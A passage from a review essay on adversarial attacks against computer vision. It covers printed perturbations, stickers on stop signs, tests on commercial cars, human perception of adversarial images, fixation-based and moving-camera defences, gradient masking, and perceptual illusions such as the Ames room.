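The network recognised five of six unaltered printed pictures, but none after 12 rounds of the attack with a budget of 4/255. It still recognised three when the attack had the same budget but didn't account for the printer and camera. An attack can therefore survive printing and photographing without a large change to the picture. But six pictures is a small test, markers kept every photograph aligned, and Xu and colleagues leave changing conditions to future work. The attacker also has to measure the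 network's error after every print, and there is no comparable measurement for a person.

Xu and colleagues call these changes imperceptible but did not test this on people. They also tried the method on a painting in 20 simulated street scenes. With a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced a detector's average precision, a standard measure of how well it finds objects, from 43% to 4%.

### Stickers on road signs

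Many physical attacks change a small area a lot instead of changing the whole surface slightly. The best-known example is the stop sign in Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Lu and colleagues later tried this attack on two detectors, without success.

Eykholt and colleagues aimed to make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They first computed a perturbation for the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, to find the regions most vulnerable to change. They then confined the perturbation to those regions, in shapes that resemble graffiti or abstract art, and optimised it over real photographs of signs from different distances and angles, as well as over simulated changes.

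| Change to the sign | Read as the chosen speed limit, 15 fixed positions | Read as the chosen speed limit, video from a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | 67% | – |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers, second network | 80% | 87.5% |

The fixed positions were 1.5 to 12 metres away, at angles of up to 60°, but the researchers tested the widest angles only at the shortest distance. Beyond about 6 metres, they tested only the view from straight ahead. The graffiti stickers failed in five positions, all within about 3 metres, so in this case coming closer did help the viewer.

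The success rates also depend on favourable conditions. The attackers had full access to the networks and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With partly random cropping, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label only 70% of the time on the first network and 60% on the second.

### Cars on sale and painted vehicles

Researchers have also attacked the sign-recognition systems in ordinary cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. The attack used perturbations that were fitted to speed-limit signs so that the changes would be less noticeable.

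A broader test suggests that such successes do not generalise well. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, drove four car models from 2023 and 2024 towards signs with adversarial stickers designed to prevent the signs from being detected. They reproduced three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each on two networks. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign.

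Only two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three runs. Both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between networks. The cars moved at only 5 mph on sunny afternoons, so poor light and high speed do not explain the failures.

Wang and colleagues think one reason may be that the cars remember signs. They showed a sign for between one and three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work along the whole approach. If it hides the sign with probability *f*₁ in the first stretch of road, *f*₂ in the second and so on, its chance of overall success is

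*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

assuming the stretches are independent. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time in each of five stretches hides the sign only 33% of the time. A fake sign has the opposite advantage, because the car needs to accept it only once. If each of the five stretches has just a 20% chance of producing that error, the attack succeeds 67% of the time.

Attacks with a high average success rate can still usually fail against a car with a memory. With full access to a detector, Eykholt and colleagues' method hid a stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate over all distances was 57%, but Wang and colleagues estimate that it would fool a car with a memory only 6.6% of the time.

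Memory can't be the whole explanation, because all six attacks failed on a car that had no memory for stop signs, and the two successful attacks were against a car that did remember them. Differences between the cars' systems and the networks used to compute the attacks probably also mattered.

Other recent attacks cover a whole object. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, designed a paint scheme to hide a car from many detectors at once. They simulated views of the car from every compass direction, from 5 to 40 metres away and from ground level up to 50° above it, in four kinds of light. Side views weakened this attack less than they weakened earlier designs.

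They avoid fine patterns, which a camera loses or distorts as the distance changes, by penalising colour differences between neighbouring points of the texture. A row of 40 points that alternate between black and white has 39 such differences, while a row of 20 black points followed by 20 white points has only one. The penalty therefore favours large, smooth shapes, as the calculation with stripes would predict, and the car's resulting paint job is conspicuous.

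Preparing for new viewpoints can also help an attacker who is limited to small changes. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) optimised digital perturbations over simulated changes of perspective. In one test, this raised the attack's success rate against a network they had not used from 13.7% to 49.3%. Stretching the image irregularly raised it only to 23.0%. This suggests that patterns which tolerate realistic changes of view rely less on the peculiarities of one network, although the attack was digital rather than physical.

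### Human and machine budgets on one scale

The experiments on people and those on networks state their budgets in different units. An L2 budget can be converted into a typical change per colour value:

typical change = 255 × L2 / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of colour values in the picture. A 224 by 224 pixel colour picture has 150,528 of them, so the budget of 30 that Gaziv and colleagues used on people corresponds to a typical change of about 20 grey levels out of 255. The last column of the table converts the other budgets for the same picture size.

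| Experiment | Who or what saw the picture | Change per colour value, in grey levels | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | People | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
| Xu and colleagues, printed pictures | A network, through a camera | Up to 4 | Up to 6 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, largest budget | A network, through a camera | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
| Gaziv and colleagues | People | About 20 on average | 30 |
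| Elsayed and colleagues, cat-or-dog test | People, for about 63 milliseconds | Up to 32 | Up to 49 |

Whether a perturbation works depends on more than its size. The ranges of sizes that affect people and networks overlap, and perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues made with ordinary and robustified networks had very different effects on people at the same size limit.

The scale is also a poor guide to what people would notice. Brightening a whole picture by 20 levels uses an L2 budget of 30, and someone who had never seen the original might take it for a slightly bright photograph. Turning a black square of about 17 by 17 pixels white uses the same budget, and most people would spot it immediately, although it covers only 0.6% of the picture.

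Stickers are much larger on this scale. If a sticker covers 10% of a picture and changes each colour value there by 150 levels, the typical change over the whole picture is

150 × √0.1 ≈ 47 levels

This is more than in any experiment in the table. But a person looking at a sign sees an ordinary sign with a sticker on it, and does not average the change over the whole surface.

### Seeing a change and suspecting an attack

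Eykholt and colleagues relied on people seeing their stickers without suspecting an attack, but did not test whether people would. They describe the stickers as visible but inconspicuous, and chose shapes that resemble graffiti so that the attack would "hide in the human psyche".

To find out, researchers would have to compare the altered signs with signs that carry ordinary graffiti. Vision scientists often measure how well people tell two things apart by

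*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Zero means that people can't tell the two apart. Suppose they report a mark on 99% of signs with adversarial stickers and on 2% of clean signs. Then *d*′ is about 4.4, so the stickers are very easy to see. Suppose they also suspect an attack on 60% of the signs with adversarial stickers, but on 40% of those with ordinary graffiti. Then *d*′ is only about 0.5, and people can barely tell an attack from vandalism.

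A small change to an object may be obvious next to the original but attract no attention on its own. Someone shown two versions of a picture side by side can look for differences, but a person in the street normally sees only one version of an object.

Movement pushes attackers towards larger and coarser patterns, and further glances make people more likely to see those patterns. But people often see stickers, dirt, wear and odd paint on objects, and they cannot learn why a sticker is there just by looking at it again. This weakens the claim that movement forces attackers to reveal themselves.

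An attack on a network can succeed even if everyone sees the change, as long as nobody removes it, but an attack on a person also has to change that person's judgement. The stickers were not meant to do this, and a driver who notices them can presumably still read the stop sign.

### Patterns that begin to look like their target

Perturbations made to work from many viewpoints often start to resemble the object the attacker wants the network to detect. Elsayed and colleagues pointed to two examples. People can make out computer-like features in a picture of a cat that was altered so that a network labels it "computer" from many angles. A sticker that makes networks output "toaster" also looks rather like a toaster.

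Averaging over views may explain this. Suppose the gradient from each view has a part of size 1 that all views share and an unrelated part of size 5 that differs from view to view. In a single view, the shared part makes up

1² / (1² + 5²) ≈ 4%

of the total, measured by squared size. Averaging over 100 views leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the other part to about 0.5, so the shared part now makes up 80%. If the network has learned what toasters look like from many sides, the shared part may well contain features of real toasters.

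In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can see these resemblances. One of their experiments used 106 altered objects made by Athalye and colleagues, such as an orange that a network classifies as a power drill. Each participant saw three views of an object and two labels, each with example photographs. The network had assigned one label to that object, the other came from a different object in the set, and the participant had to guess which was the network's.

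Zhou and Firestone selected objects that the network mislabelled with over 95% confidence from at least three views, and showed people the best three of those views. They report that 83% of participants picked the network's label more often than chance, and that agreement with the network was above chance for 78% of the objects.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that these figures overstate the agreement. Each participant judged 53 objects, and anyone who matched the network on 27 or more counted as above chance. Half of a group guessing at random would pass that test. On average, people matched the network on 59.55% of the objects, compared with 50% for guessing. If they guessed whenever they saw no resemblance, they based only about 19% of their answers on the pattern.

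Most people could see some resemblance in some of the objects, but it was usually weak, even though the network's confidence was very high.

Dujmović and colleagues also ran five new experiments with patterns that show no real object but that networks label confidently. In one, people chose between four labels for each pattern. When the other three labels were random, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels shared obvious features with the pattern, this fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. For example, a network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", but "lighter" and "table lamp" fit it about as well. People seem to have used colour and simple shape to rule out labels, without recognising a particular object.

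The conjecture that Zhou and Firestone call "knowable noise" holds that people will tend to see the target in an adversarial image if the perturbation is visible, robust and transferable, and if the system under attack recognises ordinary images about as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues tested patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People did worse than chance when the other labels were similar, so transfer between networks is not enough to make the target recognisable to people.

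But the conjecture also requires robustness, and none of the new experiments used objects designed to fool a network from many angles. For those objects, the evidence is still the average of 59.55%. It supports a weaker version of the conjecture, in which patterns that still fool a network despite movement tend to contain some features of their target, but often too few for people to identify it.

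### Deception or depiction

A pattern that looks like its target may not deceive anyone. When someone puts the toaster sticker next to a banana, the network labels the whole picture "toaster", but a person can see a banana and a sticker that resembles a toaster. Zhou and Firestone compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. The networks in these studies can't make that distinction because they can only output the single label that fits best.

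People's answers in a forced-choice experiment may not show what they saw. Zhou and Firestone's participants knew that they were guessing a machine's answer, so a correct guess does not mean that they mistook an orange for a drill. In another experiment, Zhou and Firestone asked people directly what a pattern was, but the participants had to pick one of 48 object names and could not answer "a meaningless pattern". Gaziv and colleagues' participants also had to choose from a list, so the same doubt applies to their answers.

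A stricter test would use real objects and let people answer in their own words. Someone who says "an orange with a drill painted on it" has seen the pattern and judged the object correctly, while someone who says "a power drill", or tries to pick it up by a handle that isn't there, has been deceived. The experimenter could also ask whether anything about the object looked altered, preferably afterwards, since the question might make people suspicious.

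A picture can also deceive. Someone who walks around a painted hole because they believe the floor is open has made a mistake. Such a mistake depends on whether the other things the person can see support the false belief. Paint can change the colours on an orange but not its outline, which stays round from every side. The drill pattern may survive every change of view as a viewer walks around the orange, but each view also gives more evidence that the object is a sphere.

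## Machines that look more than once: simulated fixations and moving cameras

Nobody can compute the best possible attack on a person, so experiments on people can't show how much eye movements would help against such an attack. Machines are better for testing this because researchers can build a network with and without fixations or a moving camera, then attack each version with full access to its workings.

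Many published tests are less demanding than that. In a transfer attack, the defence only has to disrupt a perturbation that the attacker never tuned to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the perturbation knowing how the defence works, including how it chooses its views. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a system still classifies correctly under attack. Any measured value is an upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it.

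### Several glimpses of one picture

Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019), in *Saccader*, ran an early direct test on networks that look at a few patches of a picture one after another and ignore the rest. They attacked the networks themselves, whereas Luo and colleagues had only tried perturbations designed for a different crop. One attack followed the gradient, and the other estimated it from the network's outputs. Even when the perturbation budget was only 2/255, looking at patches gave no meaningful robustness on its own.

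Later systems imitated more of the eye. Vuyyuru and colleagues (2020) sampled pictures densely near a fixation point and sparsely elsewhere. R-Blur, a defence from 2023, blurs a picture and removes its colour increasingly with distance from the fixation point. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran and colleagues (2020) gave a network several glances and also trained it on adversarial examples. More glances made the network harder to attack, even when the attacks became stronger, which the paper called a "computational race". But each glance also adds computation, and adversarial training had already made the network more robust, so the result does not isolate the effect of looking in different places.

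Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2025), in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, tested two systems that were not designed as defences. GFNet first processes a shrunken copy of the whole picture, then several crops whose positions it chooses. FALcon starts from a grid of points, widens a window around each promising one until the window seems to hold the whole object, and classifies the window it is most confident about. Under transfer attacks, the two systems were 2% to 21% more accurate than ordinary networks. They also did 1.5 to 2 times as well on unaltered photographs that are hard for networks to classify, so part of the benefit may be unrelated to perturbations.

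An earlier version of the paper, Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), shows how much of the protection comes simply from shrinking the picture. The researchers computed perturbations of up to 8/255 on ordinary networks, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. They tested these on GFNet and on ResNet-50, both at full size and after shrinking the altered picture from 224 to 96 pixels across.

| System | Correct without an attack | Attack computed on ResNet-34 | Attack computed on ResNet-50 |
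|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, full-size picture | 76% | 31% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, shrunken picture | 52% | 46% | 46% |
| GFNet, shrunken picture and crops | 76% | 58% | 52% |

Just shrinking the images raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 0% to 46%, and GFNet reached only 52%. The remaining difference may come from training, because GFNet had learned to recognise small pictures and ResNet-50 had not. With shrunken images, the attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by a smaller proportion than GFNet's. These figures are little evidence that the additional fixations protected GFNet.

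An attacker can also allow for the shrinking. When Mukherjee and colleagues shrank the pictures before computing the perturbations, GFNet's accuracy fell to 34% under the attack computed on ResNet-34 and 18% under the one computed on ResNet-50. ResNet-50's accuracy was much lower, at 13% and 0.3%. But the attacks on GFNet were still transfer attacks, and they did not account for where GFNet would look.

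Mukherjee and colleagues mapped which of FALcon's starting points led to the right answer before and after an attack. Fewer starting points succeeded after the attack, but in their examples several around the object still did. A perturbation that works from one fixation can therefore fail from another. However, the attacker computed the perturbation without taking any of these fixations into account, and could have tried to make it work from all of them.

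### Filling in the parts between fixations

Liu, Ts’o and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER-AiD*, built a system around the hypothesis that the brain samples part of a scene closely and fills in the rest. It divides a picture into a grid of 16 squares and works as follows:

1. Keep every pixel in one square, which acts as the fovea, and a random 6% of the pixels elsewhere.
2. Rebuild the whole picture with a network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like and that remembers the earlier glimpses.
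3. Choose another square and repeat, for three glimpses in all.
4. Give the rebuilt picture to an ordinary classifier.

The share of pixels that the system sees at least once is about

3/16 + 13/16 × (1 − 0.94³) ≈ 33%

The attacker's changes to the other two thirds never enter the system. A second network learns by trial and error which square to look at next. Its reward is the classifier's confidence when the answer is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. If the classifier answers "dog" with 80% confidence, the reward is 0.8 for a picture of a dog and −0.8 for a picture of a cat.

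Liu and colleagues attacked the system with a strong gradient method. The table shows robust accuracy with ResNet-50 as the classifier.

| System | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| Five fixations chosen by hand | 51% | 48% | 37% |
| Fixations chosen by the network | 55% | 52% | 40% |

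With a smaller classifier and a budget of 2/255, the full system kept 17.5% accuracy, compared with 2.7% for R-Blur and 0% for the method of Vuyyuru and colleagues. Fixations chosen by hand already produced most of these gains.

The attack was also only partly adaptive. It did not account for how the network chose its fixations, because that choice has no gradient. Liu and colleagues argue that the lack of a gradient protects the system against gradient-based attacks, though they acknowledge that the test does not fairly measure what the learned fixations contribute. *Saccader*, however, found that the lack of a gradient did not by itself make its own networks robust.

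Transfer attacks allowed a fairer comparison of random and learned fixations. With an attack budget of 16/255, random fixations raised average accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points, depending on the attack and the network used to compute it. Learned fixations raised it by 10 to 22 points. Random fixations achieved 67% to 82% of the gain from learned fixations. Most of the benefit therefore came from sampling few pixels and rebuilding the rest, perhaps helped by looking in several places, and less came from choosing where to look.

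Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that estimates the gradient, instead of computing it, by making small random changes to the image and observing the network's answers. With a budget of 4/255, six networks averaged 56.5% accuracy with the defence and 46.7% without it. The undefended accuracy suggests that the attack was weak, since the gradient method with the same budget had left undefended ResNet-50 with no correct answers.

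### A defence modelled on microsaccades

Another defence shows how much a fully adaptive attack can change the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reasoned that the brain judges a stream of slightly different images, while a network usually judges one. They tested this idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories.

Their classifier receives four copies of each picture at once, with resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. The system adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to 3 pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. A shift of 3 pixels is about 9% of the picture's width, which would be about 1.3° on the 14.2°-wide pictures that Elsayed and colleagues showed people in 2018. That is within the range that Fort and Lakshminarayanan give for microsaccades.

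The second part of the defence combines answers from several of the network's layers, and has little to do with eye movements. A perturbation that fools the final layer often affects earlier layers less. The rule for combining the answers, called CrossMax, limits the influence of any one layer. Suppose three layers score a picture of a cat, and an attack has badly fooled the third.

| Layer | Score for cat | Score for dog | Cat, after subtracting the layer's top score | Dog, after subtracting the layer's top score |
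|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Third | 1 | 9 | −8 | 0 |

An ordinary average gives 3.3 for cat and 4.7 for dog, so the fooled layer makes the system's answer wrong. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's top score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each label's top score across the layers, which is zero for both labels here. Finally, the simplest version takes the middle value for each label. This gives 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the system correctly answers cat.

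Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a budget of 8/255. They did not train the system on adversarial examples. They found that attacks on it produced changes people could recognise, such as features of the target animal, which suggested that it judged pictures more as people do.

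Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that most of this robustness was not real. They trained the system with its published code and measured 62% and 48% accuracy under AutoAttack. A stronger attack reduced these figures to 11% and 14%.

Gradient masking causes the difference. A defence masks its gradients when they no longer point towards nearby adversarial examples. These examples still exist, but an attacker who follows the gradient has trouble finding them.

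CrossMax can have this effect. In the example above, the final score for dog depends only on the second layer. Slightly raising the first layer's score for dog would not change the result, so the gradient contains no information about how to raise it, even though a larger change would affect the result. The layer that supplies the middle value can also change during the attack, which changes the direction the attacker should follow.

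Randomness also hides the gradient by adding noise to it. Suppose that brightening a pixel helps the attacker by 1 unit on average, but the random shifts and noise add an error with a standard deviation of 4 units. A single gradient then has the right sign only about 60% of the time. Averaging 100 gradients reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.4 units, and the average has the right sign more than 99% of the time. Expectation over transformation uses this kind of averaging.

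Zhang and colleagues found signs of the problem before they improved the attack. They plotted the network's error for many small changes to a picture and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother when they fixed the random settings. As a test, they also retrained the last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack code found one in only 60% of cases.

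They then built their attack in stages. Each row of the table adds to the one above, starting from the gradient attack.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 64% |
| AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54% | 35% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 33% | 22% |
| Averaged over the random changes | 28% | 20% |
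| Further tuning, including more averaging | 11% | 14% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from computing the perturbation on a simplified copy without CrossMax. After that, it was routine to average over the random shifts, noise and colour changes, which were the part of the defence that imitated eye movements. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 pictures from each collection, so the CIFAR-10 result is uncertain by about 6 percentage points, far too little to explain the fall from 62% to 11%.

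An earlier version of the paper, titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, overstated the attack's damage because a programming error allowed perturbations up to ten times the size limit. Fort found the error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered pictures and checking them with a separate program.

Random changes had failed as a defence before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke a system that randomly resized each picture and placed it at a random position in a blank frame. Its inventors had tested it only against attacks computed for a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, the strongest of which left it with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced its accuracy to zero by averaging over the whole range of sizes and positions. Other defences also failed. According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of nine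 papers on defences at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on gradient masking.

Microsaccades may still make people more robust, since the brain may not combine its views as this network does. But the network is no longer good evidence that they do. Zhang and colleagues also warn against treating perturbations that look meaningful to people as a sign of robustness, because this network produced them, as many robust networks do, but was not very robust.

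### Cameras that choose their next view

All of these systems resample a flat picture, so a new fixation can't reveal anything the picture did not already contain. A moving camera can provide new information, such as a view of the side of a face that the attacker's pattern does not cover, or evidence that the pattern lies on a flat surface.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, tested this idea on face recognition. The system has to decide whether two faces belong to the same person. The attacker puts patterned glasses on one face, covering 8% of the picture. The pattern is meant either to make the system accept a stranger as a particular person (impersonation) or to stop it from recognising someone (dodging).

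The test is run in simulation, with three-dimensional faces reconstructed from photographs of celebrities. At each step, one network combines the new picture with information from earlier ones and updates its answer. A second network, the policy, uses the same information to control how the camera turns. The camera can move about 20° to either side and 14° up or down. These limits keep the pattern in view. A person could move until the pattern was out of sight, so the test leaves out one of the most obvious advantages of moving.

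Wu and colleagues trained both networks together to reduce errors. They show that, under idealised conditions, this teaches the camera to choose the view that most reduces its uncertainty:

*H*(*y* | *b*) − *H*(*y* | *b*, *o*)

Here *y* is the right answer, *b* is the information the system already has and *o* is the new view. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the system assigns equal probability to two answers, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If a new view makes one of them 90% likely, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the view provides 0.53 bits of information.

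Choosing the best next view does not always produce the best series of views. The camera tended to return to angles it had already tried. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, therefore trained a new version to plan up to 16 steps ahead, where the first had used four. They used reinforcement learning, in which the camera learns by trial and error from a reward:

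*r*ₜ = *L*ₜ₋₁ − *γL*ₜ

*L*ₜ is the error after step *t*, and *γ* is a discount that controls how much later rewards count. Suppose *γ* is 1 and the error falls from 2.0 to 1.2, rises to 1.4 and then falls to 0.3. The rewards are 0.8, −0.2 and 1.1, which add up to a total improvement of 1.7. A view that briefly makes the answer worse can be worthwhile if it leads to a much better answer later.

Wu and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their system, which helps separate the effect of movement from that of the network that combines the views. The table gives the success rate of impersonation attacks, so lower numbers are better for the defence. The attacker computed the first pattern for a fixed view and the second by averaging over changes such as rotation and lighting. The attacker designed the third to work on a three-dimensional face seen from up to 15° left, right, up or down.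 The last column gives results for an adaptive attack.

| System | Fixed view | Rotation and lighting | Three-dimensional views | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Random views with an ordinary face-recognition network | 4% | 5% | 77% | 77% |
| Random views with the learned combination | 18% | 19% | 31% | 31% |
| Chosen views with the learned combination | 3% | 4% | 11% | 16% |
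| The same, also trained with random patterns on the faces | 4% | 3% | 7% | 8% |

The second row is close to a direct test of the argument for active sensing. Random movement almost completely defeated the patterns that the attacker had not prepared for a moving camera. It also defeated the pattern averaged over rotation and lighting, so preparing for the wrong kinds of change did not help. But when the pattern was prepared for three-dimensional views, the attack still succeeded 77% of the time against random movement. This supports the view that movement mainly increases the effort an attack requires.

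The other rows show that a viewer can still gain a lot from several views by combining them well. The learned combination reduced the success rate of the three-dimensional pattern from 77% to 31%, and choosing the views reduced it further to 11%. With random views, however, the learned combination did worse than the ordinary network against the simpler patterns.

Yang and colleagues trained their version with precomputed adversarial patterns, so some of its robustness came from exposure to attacks rather than from movement. The three-dimensional attack succeeded 13% of the time without these patterns in training and 7% with them, a fairly small difference compared with the fall from 77% in the earlier experiment.

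*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects a robot arm by finding suspicious regions in its camera image and editing them. Under one type of attack, this raised the robot's success rate from 0% to 53%. The robot moves to complete its task, so the result is evidence for editing the image rather than for active sensing, in which a robot moves to get a better view.

### Attacks that allow for the camera's choices

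Wu and colleagues tried four adaptive attacks on the complete system:

- Average over random camera movements, so that the pattern works for many possible series of views.
- Corrupt the information that the system carries from one view to the next.
- Make the policy keep the camera still, while also causing a wrong answer.
- Compute the gradient through all four views, including the policy's choices.

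| Adaptive attack | Impersonation | Dodging |
|---|---|---|
| Average over random movements | 8% | 22% |
| Corrupt the stored information | 1% | 10% |
| Keep the camera still | 9% | 17% |
| Follow the gradient through all four views | 7% | 16% |

These are good results for the moving camera, since undefended systems failed nearly every time, but a better attack may exist. The last attack uses the most accurate information about the system, so it should do at least as well as the first. Instead it did worse, which Wu and colleagues attribute to gradients that become extremely small or large along the way. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, the direct attack similarly did worse than one computed on a simplified copy, and further work then greatly reduced the defence's accuracy.

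In that experiment's comparison of random and chosen views, the adaptive attack averaged over random camera movements. This average accurately describes a camera that moves at random, but only roughly describes one that chooses its views. Part of the fall from 31% to 16% may come from this mismatch, and an attacker who could predict the camera's choices more accurately might reverse some of it.

The later version by Yang and colleagues did somewhat better on faces, where adaptive attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time for impersonation and 14% for dodging. It did less well at identifying three-dimensional objects. In that test, the pattern covered 20% of the object's outline as seen from the front, and the camera could move up to 90° to either side and as far as directly overhead. Ordinary attacks succeeded 2% to 4% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 29% of the time.

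Even so, the moving system was the most robust of the eight defences in the object test. The adaptive attacks succeeded between 45% and 100% of the time against the other seven, which did not move. The wide range of camera positions may explain part of the advantage, because a pattern on the front of an object is hard to see from the side. A person who walks around an object benefits in the same way, unless the attacker has covered the whole object with the pattern.

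The benefit was smaller in a simulated street, where Wu and colleagues put adversarial patterns on billboards to make a detector miss vehicles. One attack lowered the detector's average precision from 46.6% to 30.6%. The moving camera raised it to 39.4%. A simple filter that smooths out suspiciously sharp detail raised it to 36.5% without any camera movement, which is about two thirds of the same gain. Wu and colleagues designed these attacks against the detector without accounting for the camera's policy.

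The experiments on faces are the best evidence from machines that looking from several places can protect a viewer against an attacker who expects it. Movement alone did not achieve this, and most of the protection depended on how the system chose and combined its views. A stricter test would compare a still and a moving camera with the same combining network, training and number of pictures, and would design a separate adaptive attack for each. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the remaining protection comes from the new views and how much from the additional processing.

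## Objects and scenes that deceive a moving observer

Like the moving camera in the face-recognition tests, people have to combine their views. They do this using assumptions, such as that rooms are rectangular and faces bulge outwards. Some physical objects are deceptive because they break these assumptions. A viewer who is free to look around notices the deception almost at once with some of these objects, but not with others.

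### A room built for one eye

The American scientist Adelbert Ames Jr. patented a distorted room in 1940. Through a peephole it looks rectangular, but one back corner is much further away than the other, and the walls, floor and ceiling slope to hide this. When two adults of the same height stand in these corners, the one in the nearer corner looks far taller.

The trick works because a single still eye receives the direction of each point but not its distance. If the eye is at the origin and *Z* is the distance straight ahead, a point at (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) appears in the image at

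(*X* / *Z*, *Y* / *Z*)

Multiplying all three of a point's coordinates, measured from the eye, by the same positive number leaves its position in the image unchanged. The builder can therefore start from an ordinary room and slide each corner along its line of sight, as long as the walls stay flat. Suppose both back corners of the ordinary room are 3 metres away, and the builder slides the left one out to 6 metres. A person standing there appears half as tall in the image as an equally tall person in the right corner. Since both seem equally far away, the viewer sees the person on the left as half the other's height.

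If the eye moves sideways by a distance *s*, the images of the two corners no longer shift together. The difference, in radians, is about

*s* × (1/3 − 1/6)

Opening the other eye, 6.5 centimetres away, produces a difference of 37 arcminutes, more than 50 times the clinical threshold for disparity. Moving sideways by 2 millimetres produces a difference of about 1.1 arcminutes, close to the threshold for motion parallax. *Hughes's Reverspectives* (Papathomas and Hughes, 2019) accordingly notes that people have to view an Ames room with one eye and from a single point. An attacker could use such a room only against someone who agreed to look through a peephole.

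### Camouflage and false edges

Many animals have bold patterns that break up their outline, which biologists call disruptive coloration. In one form, edge enhancement, light patches get lighter and dark patches darker where they meet, so the boundary looks like a step in depth between two objects.

Adams, Graf and Anderson (2019) tested whether seeing with two eyes defeats this camouflage in *Disruptive coloration and binocular disparity*. Thirty people searched for computer-generated snakes among thousands of leaves, at an effective distance of 57 centimetres. In half the trials each eye saw its own view, and in the other half both eyes saw the same picture. They also compared even light with light from one direction, which cast strong shadows.

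| Effect on search time | Same picture to both eyes | Separate view for each eye |
|---|---|---|
| Delay caused by enhanced edges | 436 ms | 96 ms (not significant) |
| Time saved by directional light | 541 ms | 310 ms |

Stereo vision hardly helped people find snakes that lacked enhanced edges. Its main benefit was therefore to expose the false edges, as expected from the argument for active sensing. Directional light made the snakes easier to find, probably because of their long shadows, but the enhanced edges caused about as much delay as they did in even light.

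The benefit of stereo vision should shrink quickly with distance. The leaves lay up to 1.5 centimetres deep, which gives a disparity of about 10 arcminutes at 57 centimetres but only 6 arcseconds at ten times that distance. Adams and colleagues suggest that enhanced edges may also work better in weak light or when foliage partly hides the animal.

*Camouflage Using Surface Disruption* did not test head movements. Motion parallax provides depth information similar to that from stereo vision, but the paper describes it as less reliable, and moving takes time and can give the observer away. Other camouflage research offers little evidence on this because, according to the paper, almost all experiments on disruptive coloration have used flat targets.

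Glossy surfaces may mislead stereo vision. A bright highlight appears to float in front of or behind the surface to a viewer with two eyes, and it slides across the surface when the viewer moves. Adams and colleagues mention this as an untested form of camouflage.

### The hollow mask

The inside of a face mask looks like an ordinary face bulging outwards, even to someone using both eyes. Rogers and Hughes (2023), in *The turn of the dice*, discuss two explanations. One is that people have seen so many faces that they reject a hollow one as too unlikely, which would explain why the illusion is weaker when the mask is upside down. The other is that the visual system prefers outward-bulging shapes in general, since people also see hollow moulds of most other objects as solid.

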